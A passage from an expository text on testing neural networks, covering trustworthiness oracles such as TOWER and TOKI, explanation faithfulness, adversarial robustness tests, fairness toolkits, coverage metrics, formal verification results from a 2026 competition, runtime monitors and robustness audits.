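Catching a network that recognises a diseased slide by a pen mark requires finding out what the network relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for the newsgroup classifier by reading LIME's lists of words. But a heavily used classifier may make thousands of predictions a day, too many for a person to check this way. Since 2024, researchers have tried to automate the check with trustworthiness oracles, programs that label a single prediction as made for good or bad reasons.

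### The oracle problem

The term "oracle problem" comes from software testing, where a tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares what it does with what it should do. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) explains that the test oracle is whatever supplies the expected behavior, and that the oracle problem arises when testers have no oracle or can't rely on the one they have. A calculator is a good enough oracle for a program that adds up invoices, and the labels on the test set are good enough for checking a classifier's answers. But few datasets record which words or pixels a classifier ought to use, so testers usually have nothing to compare its reasons with.

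A few systems do have an exact oracle for checking explanations. The same paper tests language models that explain decisions made in a precisely specified environment. A model checker, software that computes the consequences of the available actions, can verify a claim that a decision leads to a dead end. Nobody has a comparably precise specification of pneumonia or of a good loan decision.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies of oracles built with language models. They recommend asking first what evidence supports an oracle's verdict. A written specification is a much firmer basis than what a model learned in training. Verdicts from TOWER and TOKI, the two best-documented trustworthiness oracles, could be defended only with statistics about how people use words.

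### How TOWER reaches a verdict

Cho and colleagues introduced TOWER in 2024 for programs that classify text. They reasoned that if a classifier labels a news story as sport, the words that most influenced that label should relate to sport.

TOWER first takes LIME's explanation of the prediction and keeps the five or ten most important words. It then compares each word with the name of the predicted class by means of word embeddings. A word embedding turns a word into a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

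$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Each embedding method has a threshold, and word pairs above it count as related and those below it as unrelated. TOWER can treat pairs in a narrow band around the threshold as undefined. It combines several embeddings because any single one makes mistakes.

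Suppose the predicted class is "sports", the two most important words are "goal" and "Tuesday", and there are five embedding methods. All five classify "goal" as related to "sports". Four classify "Tuesday" as unrelated, and the fifth puts it in the undefined band. The shares of related, unrelated and undefined are (1.0, 0, 0) for "goal" and (0, 0.8, 0.2) for "Tuesday", which average to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). "Related" has the largest share, so the tool labels the prediction trustworthy. If "unrelated" had the largest share, the tool would label it untrustworthy. A more lenient setting accepts a prediction if at least one of its words is related, on the theory that people may need only one good reason to trust something.

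### TOWER on noisy models and on human labels

These and a few other options give 96 possible configurations. To choose among them without human labels, Cho and colleagues trained about 1,600 simple classifiers, such as decision trees and random forests, on text collections they had damaged to different degrees by changing labels, deleting words, or introducing what they called bias. They assumed that models trained on more damaged data make predictions for worse reasons, so a good configuration would give lower scores as the damage increased.

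With the best configuration, more bias lowered the TOWER score for all four types of classifier on all five text collections. The drop between undamaged and fully damaged data ranged from 0.07 to 0.57. Deleting words usually made little difference. Cho and colleagues expected this because a model trained on fewer words can still rely on the right ones. However, they chose the configuration because its scores fell on noisy models, so the falling scores are weak evidence that TOWER detects predictions made for bad reasons.

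The other test compared TOWER with human judgment, on larger pretrained models. Cho and colleagues ran TOWER on 8,000 predictions from eight text collections and sampled 501 of them, roughly a third from each of TOWER's verdicts. Three of the researchers labelled the sample. For each text, a labeller guessed the class, then saw the prediction's ten most important words and judged whether they were good reasons for it. The team discarded texts whose class a labeller had guessed wrong, along with a few others, and kept 328. The labellers considered 293 trustworthy and 21 untrustworthy, and left 14 undefined.

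TOWER found 10 of the 21 untrustworthy predictions (a recall of 0.48), but it flagged roughly 70 predictions to do so, and only 14% of its flags were right (a precision of 0.14). Flagging predictions at random would have given a precision of about 0.06, so TOWER did better than chance, but a reviewer would have had to dismiss six flags out of seven.

Cho and colleagues looked at the 63 cases in which TOWER's verdict was the opposite of the labellers'. About half came from three collections of reviews in which the classes are named "positive" and "negative". An embedding may not place "gripping" close to the word "positive", even though a reader can see why it makes a film review positive. They suggested describing each class with a collection of words instead of its name alone. They also noted that TOWER ignores context, so it treats the "good" in "not good" like any other.

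Mughal and Bilal found that researchers mostly judge an oracle by how closely it resembles a known oracle, and less often by whether it catches planted faults. TOWER's developers tested it both ways, and it did much better on the planted faults. They concluded that noise in the training data may not be a good substitute for predictions actually made for bad reasons.

### TOKI and its keywords

Tung and colleagues, including Cho, released a second oracle called TOKI later in 2024 and published a revised paper on it in 2025. Before it assesses any prediction, TOKI builds a list of keywords for each class. It runs an explanation method on many training examples, collects the words that contributed to the predictions, and uses six embedding methods to identify those that belong with the class.

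To assess a new prediction, TOKI extracts the words most important to it and labels the prediction trustworthy if it rests mainly on keywords. A keyword can be related to the class indirectly. "Extension", for example, is related to "computer" through "file". A distance limit controls how closely words must be related. If the limit is too loose, every word becomes a keyword and TOKI labels nearly every prediction trustworthy.

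Adding the keywords raised accuracy from 0.408 to 0.922 on predictions that the team labelled itself, and from 0.103 to 0.933 on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. Accuracy on HateXplain was so low without keywords because the version that used only class names rejected almost every trustworthy prediction. This supports Cho and colleagues' diagnosis of what had gone wrong with TOWER.

TOKI is slow when it uses LIME. Finding the keywords for the team's own set took about 13 days on a laptop, though a developer has to do this only once per model. Each new prediction then took about a minute and a half, mostly to produce the explanation. A company could run this on a sample of test cases, but probably not on every prediction that a heavily used classifier makes.

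The tool also covers only predictions already known to be correct. Tung and colleagues define a trustworthy prediction as one that is correct and has plausible reasoning behind it, and they leave wrong predictions out of their tests. A developer with a labelled test set can use TOKI this way before release. In a live case, nobody yet knows whether the prediction is correct, so a user can learn from a verdict of "trustworthy" only that the words look sensible.

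### Results on 8,000 predictions

To test TOKI, Tung and colleagues assembled a benchmark of about 8,000 correct predictions, each with a label of trustworthy or untrustworthy. It draws on five datasets:

- CAMS consists of posts about mental health. The team computed the trustworthiness labels from the explanations of the predictions.
- HateXplain consists of posts that may contain hate speech. The team computed its labels from the explanations as well.
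- Dong's dataset, from 2018, covers film reviews and newsgroup messages that two simple neural networks had classified.
- For their own set, the researchers sampled 1,000 predictions by popular models on six text collections. Three trained participants guessed the class of each text, then saw the prediction with LIME's explanation and voted on whether it was trustworthy. The team kept only cases in which both the model and the participants had found the right class, and the final set has 245.
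- The researchers added a dataset called Issues in the later version of the paper.

They compared TOKI with a simple baseline that labels a prediction trustworthy if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.9. The first and last columns of figures in the table below are derived from the published error rates.

| Dataset | Labelled trustworthy | Accuracy of the confidence baseline | Accuracy of TOKI with LIME | Share of TOKI's flags that were right |
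|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 62% | 0.615 | 0.878 | 89% |
| Dong's | 87% | 0.771 | 0.930 | 79% |
| HateXplain | 91% | 0.640 | 0.933 | 63% |
| Own set | 92% | 0.861 | 0.922 | 50% |
| Issues | 98% | about 0.944 | 0.958 | 28% |

The abstract reports that TOKI achieves "142% higher accuracy" than the baseline, but the largest gain in the results is 46%, on HateXplain, and the smallest is 1.5%, on Issues. A gain of 142% would be impossible on any of these datasets, because it would raise even the lowest baseline accuracy, 0.615, to 1.49, and accuracy cannot exceed 1. On CAMS, TOKI's accuracy was 143% of the baseline's, which is a gain of 43%, so the abstract's figure may be a ratio misreported as a gain.

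A program that labelled every prediction trustworthy would also be more accurate than the confidence baseline on all five datasets. It would tie with TOKI on the team's own dataset, at 0.922, and beat it on Issues, with 0.980. But the program would be useless, because it would never flag a prediction made for bad reasons. For this kind of tool, the number of untrustworthy predictions it catches and false alarms it raises is more informative than accuracy.

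The team's own set contains 19 untrustworthy predictions and 226 trustworthy ones. TOKI caught 14 of the untrustworthy predictions (73.7%) and accepted 212 of the trustworthy ones (93.8%). It wrongly flagged the other 14 trustworthy ones, so half of its 28 flags were false alarms. The confidence baseline caught only 2 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions, so TOKI is a real improvement. It is also clearly better than TOWER, which had about six false alarms for every correct flag on a similar set.

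In the table, the share of correct flags falls steadily as untrustworthy predictions become rarer. This would happen even if TOKI were equally good on every dataset. Let *p* be the share of predictions that are untrustworthy, *d* the share of those that the tool catches, and *f* the share of trustworthy predictions that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

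On the team's own set, the tool flags 73.7% of predictions made for bad reasons (*d* = 0.737) and 6.2% of those made for good reasons (*f* = 0.062). If a classifier made only 1% of its predictions for bad reasons, about one in nine of the tool's flags would be correct at these rates. Reviewers might soon stop taking the flags seriously. A developer could still use them to decide which explanations to read first, especially if several flagged predictions shared the same odd word.

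These figures may slightly overstate TOKI's performance. Tung and colleagues set its distance limit to 0.3 because that value worked well across the benchmark, so they tuned the tool on some of the predictions they used to test it. They chose the baseline's threshold of 0.9 in a similar way.

### High confidence, bad reasons

The benchmark also suggests that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether it made a correct prediction for good reasons. In the first version of the paper, which covered four datasets, Tung and colleagues grouped the correct predictions by confidence. Depending on the dataset, 76% to 94% of those with a confidence above 0.9 were trustworthy, compared with 51% to 91% of those below 0.8. Confident predictions were therefore trustworthy somewhat more often, but the ranges overlap a great deal. No confidence threshold separated trustworthy from untrustworthy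 predictions much better than guessing would.

On these datasets, an operator who accepted only predictions with a confidence above 0.9 would still accept between 6% and 24% that were made for bad reasons, and would reject many that were made for good reasons.

### When the explanation is wrong

TOWER and TOKI check whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the classifier made its prediction. If a classifier relied on a poster's name but LIME reported that it relied on "church" and "prayer", TOKI would accept the prediction. If the classifier used those words but LIME reported the name, TOKI would raise a false alarm. Tung and colleagues list unfaithful explanations among the threats to their results, and chose LIME partly for its reputation for faithfulness.

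The benchmark can't show how often LIME conceals a bad reason, because the participants who labelled the team's own set also saw LIME's explanations. When an explanation concealed one, they would probably have called the prediction trustworthy, and the benchmark would have counted the same verdict from TOKI as correct.

The HateXplain results suggest that the problem could be large. Tung and colleagues ran TOKI with two explanation methods besides LIME. Word omission deletes one word at a time and measures how far the predicted probability drops. The gradient method calculates how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. Because the team computed the HateXplain labels from the explanations, the labels change with the method. The published error rates imply that about 9% of predictions counted as untrustworthy with LIME, 13% with word omission and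 75% with gradients.

The classifier was the same each time, so most of these verdicts depended on the explanation method. The differences don't show which method was most faithful, or whether any of them was faithful at all. TOKI's accuracy also depended on the method. On CAMS, it was 0.878 with LIME, 0.735 with word omission and 0.539 with gradients.

An oracle that relies on word associations can misjudge a prediction even when the explanation is faithful. For example, a classifier might label every post that mentions a certain religious group as hateful. Embeddings are trained on ordinary text, where the group's name may often appear near words about hatred, so TOKI could accept the name as a keyword and rate the classifier's biased predictions as trustworthy. It could also rate a sound medical prediction as untrustworthy if the classifier relied on a symptom that specialists connect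 with a disease but ordinary writing rarely does.

Developers can check a suspicious explanation by changing the input, as Tung and colleagues did when they deleted words from the Amazon review. *Seeing Why* (2026) describes a similar check on experimental image classifiers designed for quantum and optical hardware. Maps of the evidence one model used showed that it recognised leopards largely by the top edge of the picture, because the leopard photographs had a dark top row. A border two pixels wide covered 23% of the picture but typically held 89% of the evidence for "leopard". When the researchers blanked the border, the model recognised 10% of the leopards, and its overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%.

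The researchers then trimmed the photographs and retrained the model, and the border's typical share of the evidence fell to 17%. This result is much stronger than a list of suspicious words because it shows that the border affected the output and that removing the flaw changed what the model relied on. But a person still had to notice that the edge of a photograph is a bad reason for predicting a leopard.

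### Oracles for images

TOKI can't be used on X-rays because it uses embeddings to compare words, and pixels provide no words to compare with "pneumonia". An image oracle first has to translate what the network responds to into named concepts.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an image classifier's prediction depends on particular concepts. It uses a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts, such as "harbour" and "forest", and CLIP, a model that represents pictures and phrases in the same numerical space. A simple formula converts the classifier's internal values for an image into CLIP's space, where a program erases chosen concepts. The program then converts the result back and runs the rest of the classifier to test whether the prediction changes.

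By repeating this, the program finds small sets of concepts that are enough to preserve the prediction, and small sets whose removal changes it. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, marks every concept in the vocabulary as relevant or irrelevant to the class. An explanation is fully plausible if every concept present in it is relevant and every absent concept is irrelevant.

Unlike TOKI, this method tests whether a concept affects the output. Canizales and colleagues applied it to five classifiers of everyday photographs and satellite images. Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but a significant share mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. Some of the irrelevant concepts, such as water in pictures of ships, make sense as shortcuts. Others are baffling, such as "sausage", which appeared with "boat", "wreck" and "sea" in one of the most common explanations for recognising ships.

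"Sausage" could point to a fault in the classifier or to an accident of how CLIP represents the word. Canizales and colleagues raise a related doubt about their least plausible results, which came from VGG, an older type of network. The formula that converts between VGG and CLIP may have worked badly, in which case the network's reasons could be better than they look. A hospital would need to rule this out before rejecting a model on such evidence.

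Using a language model to judge relevance avoids some of the limits of word embeddings, and other researchers give the language model a larger role. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), a language model scores explanations of image classifications from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, and three researchers carried out a separate check. But seeing an explanation may mislead such a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 29.7% when a plain justification came with the answer.

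The models also rejected fewer correct answers, so they had mostly become more lenient. Generic text that made no specific case for the answer did not have this effect. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they were given explanations, so not every model has this weakness. Cai and colleagues tested how models judge answers rather than reasons, but a lenient judge would also be a poor oracle, because it would tend to pass predictions made for bad reasons when the explanation is convincing. Canizales and colleagues' procedure is probably less vulnerable to this, because Gemini classifies single concepts and isn't given an argument for the prediction.

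## What can be tested or proved about robustness and fairness?

The researchers who blanked out the border of the leopard photographs changed the input and saw the output change, so they didn't have to trust an explanation. Tools for testing robustness work the same way, usually with much smaller changes. Fairness tools compare outputs between groups of people, or between two people who differ in one respect. A developer can make these comparisons on a sample of inputs, or try to prove a statement about every input in a range.

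### Perturbation tests

A hospital assessing a chest X-ray network might add random noise or blur to its test images and measure the accuracy again. This gives a fair estimate of the network's accuracy on poor-quality images, as long as the added noise and blur resemble the flaws in the hospital's own scans. It is a poor guide to the worst case, because random noise rarely changes an image's thousands of pixels in the most harmful combination.

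An adversarial attack searches for that combination. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that began at IBM, contains dozens of attacks. One of the simplest uses the network's weights to calculate, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's error. It then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\bigr)$$

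Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct class, *L* the network's error and ε the size of the shift. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. After each step it pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

The developer attacks every test image and reports the share that the network still gets right. The share under the worst possible changes is the same or lower, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

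An annual contest between programs that try to prove or refute statements about neural networks shows roughly how much attacks miss. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that SuperSimple, an entrant that looks for violations with projected gradient descent, found 1,007 in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, used much more elaborate methods and found 1,182. But in one set of tasks, where the designers had hidden violations from gradient attacks, SuperSimple found none and the winner found 45. Attack tests are therefore a good way to find faults in ordinary networks, but when somebody has had a reason to hide faults, a test that finds none is weak evidence that there are none.

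### Fairness toolkits

AI Fairness 360, from IBM, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, are open-source libraries for measuring group fairness. They need only a table of the model's outputs, the true outcomes and each person's group, so a bank can use them on a model whose weights it has never seen. Two of the most common measures are

$$\text{demographic parity difference}=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$$

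$$\text{equal opportunity difference}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=b)$$

*A* is the applicant's group, *Ŷ* = 1 means the model approves the loan, and *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay it. The first measure compares the groups' approval rates among all applicants, and the second only among those who would repay.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in the other. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves 80 and 50. Its equal opportunity difference is zero, but its demographic parity difference is 0.30. If the bank instead approves the 65 most creditworthy applicants in each group, the approval rates are equal, but it turns down 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and none in the second. The equal opportunity difference is then 0.19 in the second group's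 favour. The bank has to decide which measure matters for its loans, and how large a gap it will accept, before a toolkit can give the model a pass or a fail.

The data limit the result as well. A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so it can't directly count the applicants it refused who would have repaid. Small groups produce unreliable figures. With 20 people in a group, a true approval rate of 80% could easily show up as 65% or 95%. A model can also treat women like men and older people like younger people on average, yet treat older women worse, and the bank will miss this unless it checks that combination. A pass therefore means that the chosen gap was small on one dataset for the groups the bank compared.

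### Does coverage predict faults?

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. For a neural network this is nearly useless, because almost any input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement, which is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one input in the test set *T*:

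$$NC(T)=\frac{|\{n:\exists x\in T,\;f_n(x)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The 10,000 images in the standard test set of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. *DeepXplore* presents neuron coverage as a much better measure of thoroughness than code coverage, but code coverage is a weak standard for comparison. Because neuron coverage counts each unit separately, a test set can cover every unit and still miss a fault that appears only when certain units are active together.

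Researchers have since devised alternatives, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than fifteen. One divides the range of each unit's outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs that fall outside that range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes DNNCov, a tool that calculates six such measures for the same tests so a developer can compare the measures.

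For a hospital or a car maker, coverage is useful only if tests with higher coverage find more faults or lead to a more reliable network. The evidence that measures based on units meet this standard is weak. The title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined NLC, a leading measure from 2023 based on how much the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. They found that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, if two inputs give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

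The developers of NLC suggested ignoring any input that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the inputs with +5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order could reduce the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop. Kim and colleagues describe a more promising approach, which ignores the units and counts combinations of features in the inputs. This count correlates strongly with the number of faults found.

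Engineers can also measure how well their tests cover the situations a system will meet. *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks*, from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes NNDK, a set of tools that includes such a measure. With ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and a closed road, there are 1,024 possible scenes. Covering every combination of two conditions is much easier, because six well-chosen scenes include all 180 of them. But those six scenes could miss a fault that appears only on a closed road in the rain at night, because it involves three conditions. Even full coverage shows only that the engineers have tried the listed situations, so they still have to check that the network's outputs were right.

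### Proving that no small change matters

An attack tries some of the altered images within a limit, whereas formal verification tries to cover all of them. The usual property is that no input within distance ε of a given input changes the class. If *y* is the class that the network gives to *x*, this means

$$\max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;f_y(x')>f_j(x')\quad\text{for every other class } j$$

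where *f* with a subscript is the network's score for that class. A verifier has three possible results. It can prove the property, produce a counterexample, or run out of time, in which case the property may be either true or false.

Verifiers use bound propagation to avoid checking images one at a time. They start with the range of each input and calculate the range that each layer's outputs must lie in. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and computes

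$$\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

An engineer wants to prove that the result never exceeds 0.3. Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU gives at most 0.2, and simple interval bounds put the sum at no more than 0.4. That bound is too loose to prove the 0.3 limit, even though the limit holds. The two differences can't both be positive, so one ReLU is always zero and the sum never exceeds 0.2. Interval bounds lose this information because they treat the two terms as unrelated.

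Branch-and-bound recovers it by splitting the problem. When *x₁* is at least as large as *x₂*, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most 0.2. When *x₂* is larger, the roles swap. The bound is 0.2 in both cases, so the engineer has a proof.

Better verifiers often need fewer splits because they bound each ReLU with a straight line instead of a single number. For an input *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) is never more than 0.5*z* + 0.1. Adding the lines for the two terms cancels the *z* parts and gives 0.2 without a split. But for ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) + ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1), with the same input ranges, the lines give 0.3, although the true maximum is again 0.2. To prove a limit of 0.25, a verifier would have to split on the signs of both terms, which makes four cases. In the worst case, each further ReLU doubles the number of cases, which is why verifiers run out of time on large networks.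 The contest winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits when that is not enough.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran a contest between 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool got 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%) and all 245 in a second track. SuperSimple, which follows its attack with bound propagation but never splits, solved 1,551 in the main track. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks, which are sets of related tasks.

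| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Time limit per task | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences put to chatbots (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
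| Objects in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Everyday photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A property counts as solved whether it is proved or refuted, so a high solving rate doesn't mean that the networks are robust. The most accurate of the three traffic-sign networks recognised 96% of German signs, but no tool could prove any robustness property for any of the three. The winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 tasks. These tasks covered only nine images, and the limit on how much each pixel could change ranged from 1 to 15.

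A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of the network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. It left 77 tasks unsolved for vision transformers more than a thousand times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the transformer benchmark excluded properties that a simple method could prove.

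Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such network, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, got 83.5% of the test images right, and the verifier could prove 66.0% both right and robust when each pixel could change by 2/255 of its range. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 got 57.2% right, with 35.5% proved robust. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image. For a wider network at the 2/255 limit, it proved robustness for 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

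### Can a buyer rely on the verifier?

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but there is no equally simple check for a proof. The contest accepts a verdict of "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth in the main track, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, compared with the winner's 123. No other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of these proofs, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the tasks with counterexamples, so their absence is weak evidence that all 200 proofs are correct.

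Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one verdict that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 such verdicts. The winner gave one, in the tasks with hidden violations. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second and gave none. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a buyer could run two unrelated verifiers on the properties that matter most.

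Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running it rounds numbers, so an input very close to the boundary between two classes can get different results on different machines.

### A proof covers only the property written down

A network that labels every X-ray healthy is provably robust in the sense described above, because its output never changes. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network could also have been provably robust on many images while relying on which hospital they came from. A proof about an X-ray from Mount Sinai covers only images within a tiny distance ε of it, which would not include an X-ray from Indiana. A proof about the test images also doesn't cover the next patient's scan. The hospital would have to run the verifier again on that scan, and could then prove only that the output is stable, not that it is correct, because nobody yet knows the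 right diagnosis.

These properties often cover changes far smaller than those that occur in use. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but they covered movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. Some failures come from much larger changes. Mamun and colleagues describe a system that recognises a wearer's activity from two motion sensors. If one sensor switches off to save power, accuracy can fall drastically, and a proof about slight changes to both sensors' readings would not cover this failure.

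The right property can be hard to write down for language. The safeNLP tasks concern medical questions to chatbots and users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways that kept its meaning, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to show that the network classified every point in the box correctly. Some of these points may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be a question a patient could ask. A patient might also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

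Some properties are much closer to what engineers want to know. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One type of property requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when a sensor reading changes, and another requires it to stay in a given range under given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 tasks in this set and refuted 17 of the properties. An engineer can act directly on a counterexample to one of these properties, because it consists of sensor readings for which the estimate breaks a rule the engineer chose.

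Verification can also check a form of fairness, namely that two loan applicants who are identical except for their sex always get the same decision. The developers of NNV, another entrant, list fairness among the properties their tool can check. A new file format that many of the 2026 tools supported makes it easier to write properties that compare two runs of the same network. Unlike the group measures, a fairness proof covers every possible applicant in the stated range and needs no data on repayment. But a network that never receives the applicant's sex satisfies the property automatically. It could still approve far fewer women if it relied on occupation or working hours, and only a comparison of the groups would reveal that.

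### Monitors that run during operation

Since no set of tests or proofs covers every input a network will receive, some developers add a monitor that checks each input while the system is in use. The monitor can use the uncertainty scores described earlier. The one in fortiss' toolbox instead uses the activity of chosen units inside the network. It runs the training data through the network and records which of these units are on for each example. In operation, it raises an alarm if a new input produces a pattern that no training example produced.

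Watching many units may cause false alarms. Forty units have about a trillion possible patterns, and a million training images could produce at most one in a million of them, so many harmless images might set off the alarm. A developer could watch fewer units or accept patterns that differ slightly from a recorded one, but the monitor would then miss more unfamiliar inputs. fortiss gives no rates of false alarms or missed cases, so a buyer would have to measure both on its own data.

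An alarm means that the input is unfamiliar to the network, which may still classify it correctly. The monitor may also miss a shortcut that the network learned in training, because it raises no alarm when the network responds as it did to something in training. Its usefulness also depends on what can be done after an alarm. A hospital can send the scan to a radiologist, but a car on a freeway needs a safe way to stop.

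Operators can also track a system's average behavior over months. Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, argue that transport companies should continuously monitor robustness and fairness as well as accuracy. Such monitoring is slower than checking single inputs, particularly when it takes a long time to learn the true outcome. For example, a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower has repaid.

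### What auditors of robustness need

An auditor has to judge whether all this evidence supports a particular conclusion about a system. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) used 74 studies to derive 43 requirements for this task, then asked 128 people with relevant experience to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". This is limited support for the list, because only 8% of the people invited responded, and few specialists would object to requirements such as good data or clear documentation. Nobody has yet tested whether the list improves real audits.

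The most useful requirement is that an audit begin with a precise claim. For example, an auditor can test whether a named version of the network keeps at least 90% accuracy on a hospital's X-rays when noise of a stated strength is added, but "the network is robust" is too vague to test. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another, so a good result with noise would not support a claim about blur or a new scanner. The auditor should also record which conditions the audit left out and why.

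The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can run noise tests and compare groups, but most verifiers need the weights, and checking for gaps in the training data requires the data itself. Two survey respondents pointed out that many systems depend on models, data or services from other companies, which the original list had missed. This became the 44th requirement. If an outside supplier refuses access, the auditor has to say how that limits the conclusion.

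Owotogbe and colleagues also want auditors to repeat the assessment when the model, the data or the conditions of use change. The need is especially clear for formal proofs, because each proof applies to one exact set of weights. After retraining, even on better data, the developer has to run the verifier again.

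## How is the quality of an explanation measured, and do the measures agree?

The verdicts on hate speech in TOKI's benchmark depended heavily on the choice of explanation method. People who read explanations run into the same problem. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that 84% of the practitioners in a 2024 study by Krishna and colleagues had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients often contradicted one another on four real datasets. The practitioners had no agreed way to decide which explanation to believe, so they relied on rules of thumb.

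A US lender that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If LIME ranks a short credit history first and SHAP ranks high debts first, the lender needs to know which describes the model better. Nobody can look up the right explanation of a neural network's output, so researchers have proposed explanation measures, which are formulas or tests that score the quality of an explanation. Many papers call them XAI (explainable AI) metrics.

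### Measuring faithfulness by deleting inputs

If an explanation names the words a classifier relied on, deleting those words should change the output. Most measures of faithfulness build on this idea. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight of them in a common notation. Let *s(x)* be the model's score for the class it predicted for the input *x*. A rationale *R* is a subset of the input that an explanation presents as the basis of the output. An assessor can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the features with the highest numbers. Two of the best-known measures are then

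$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})$$

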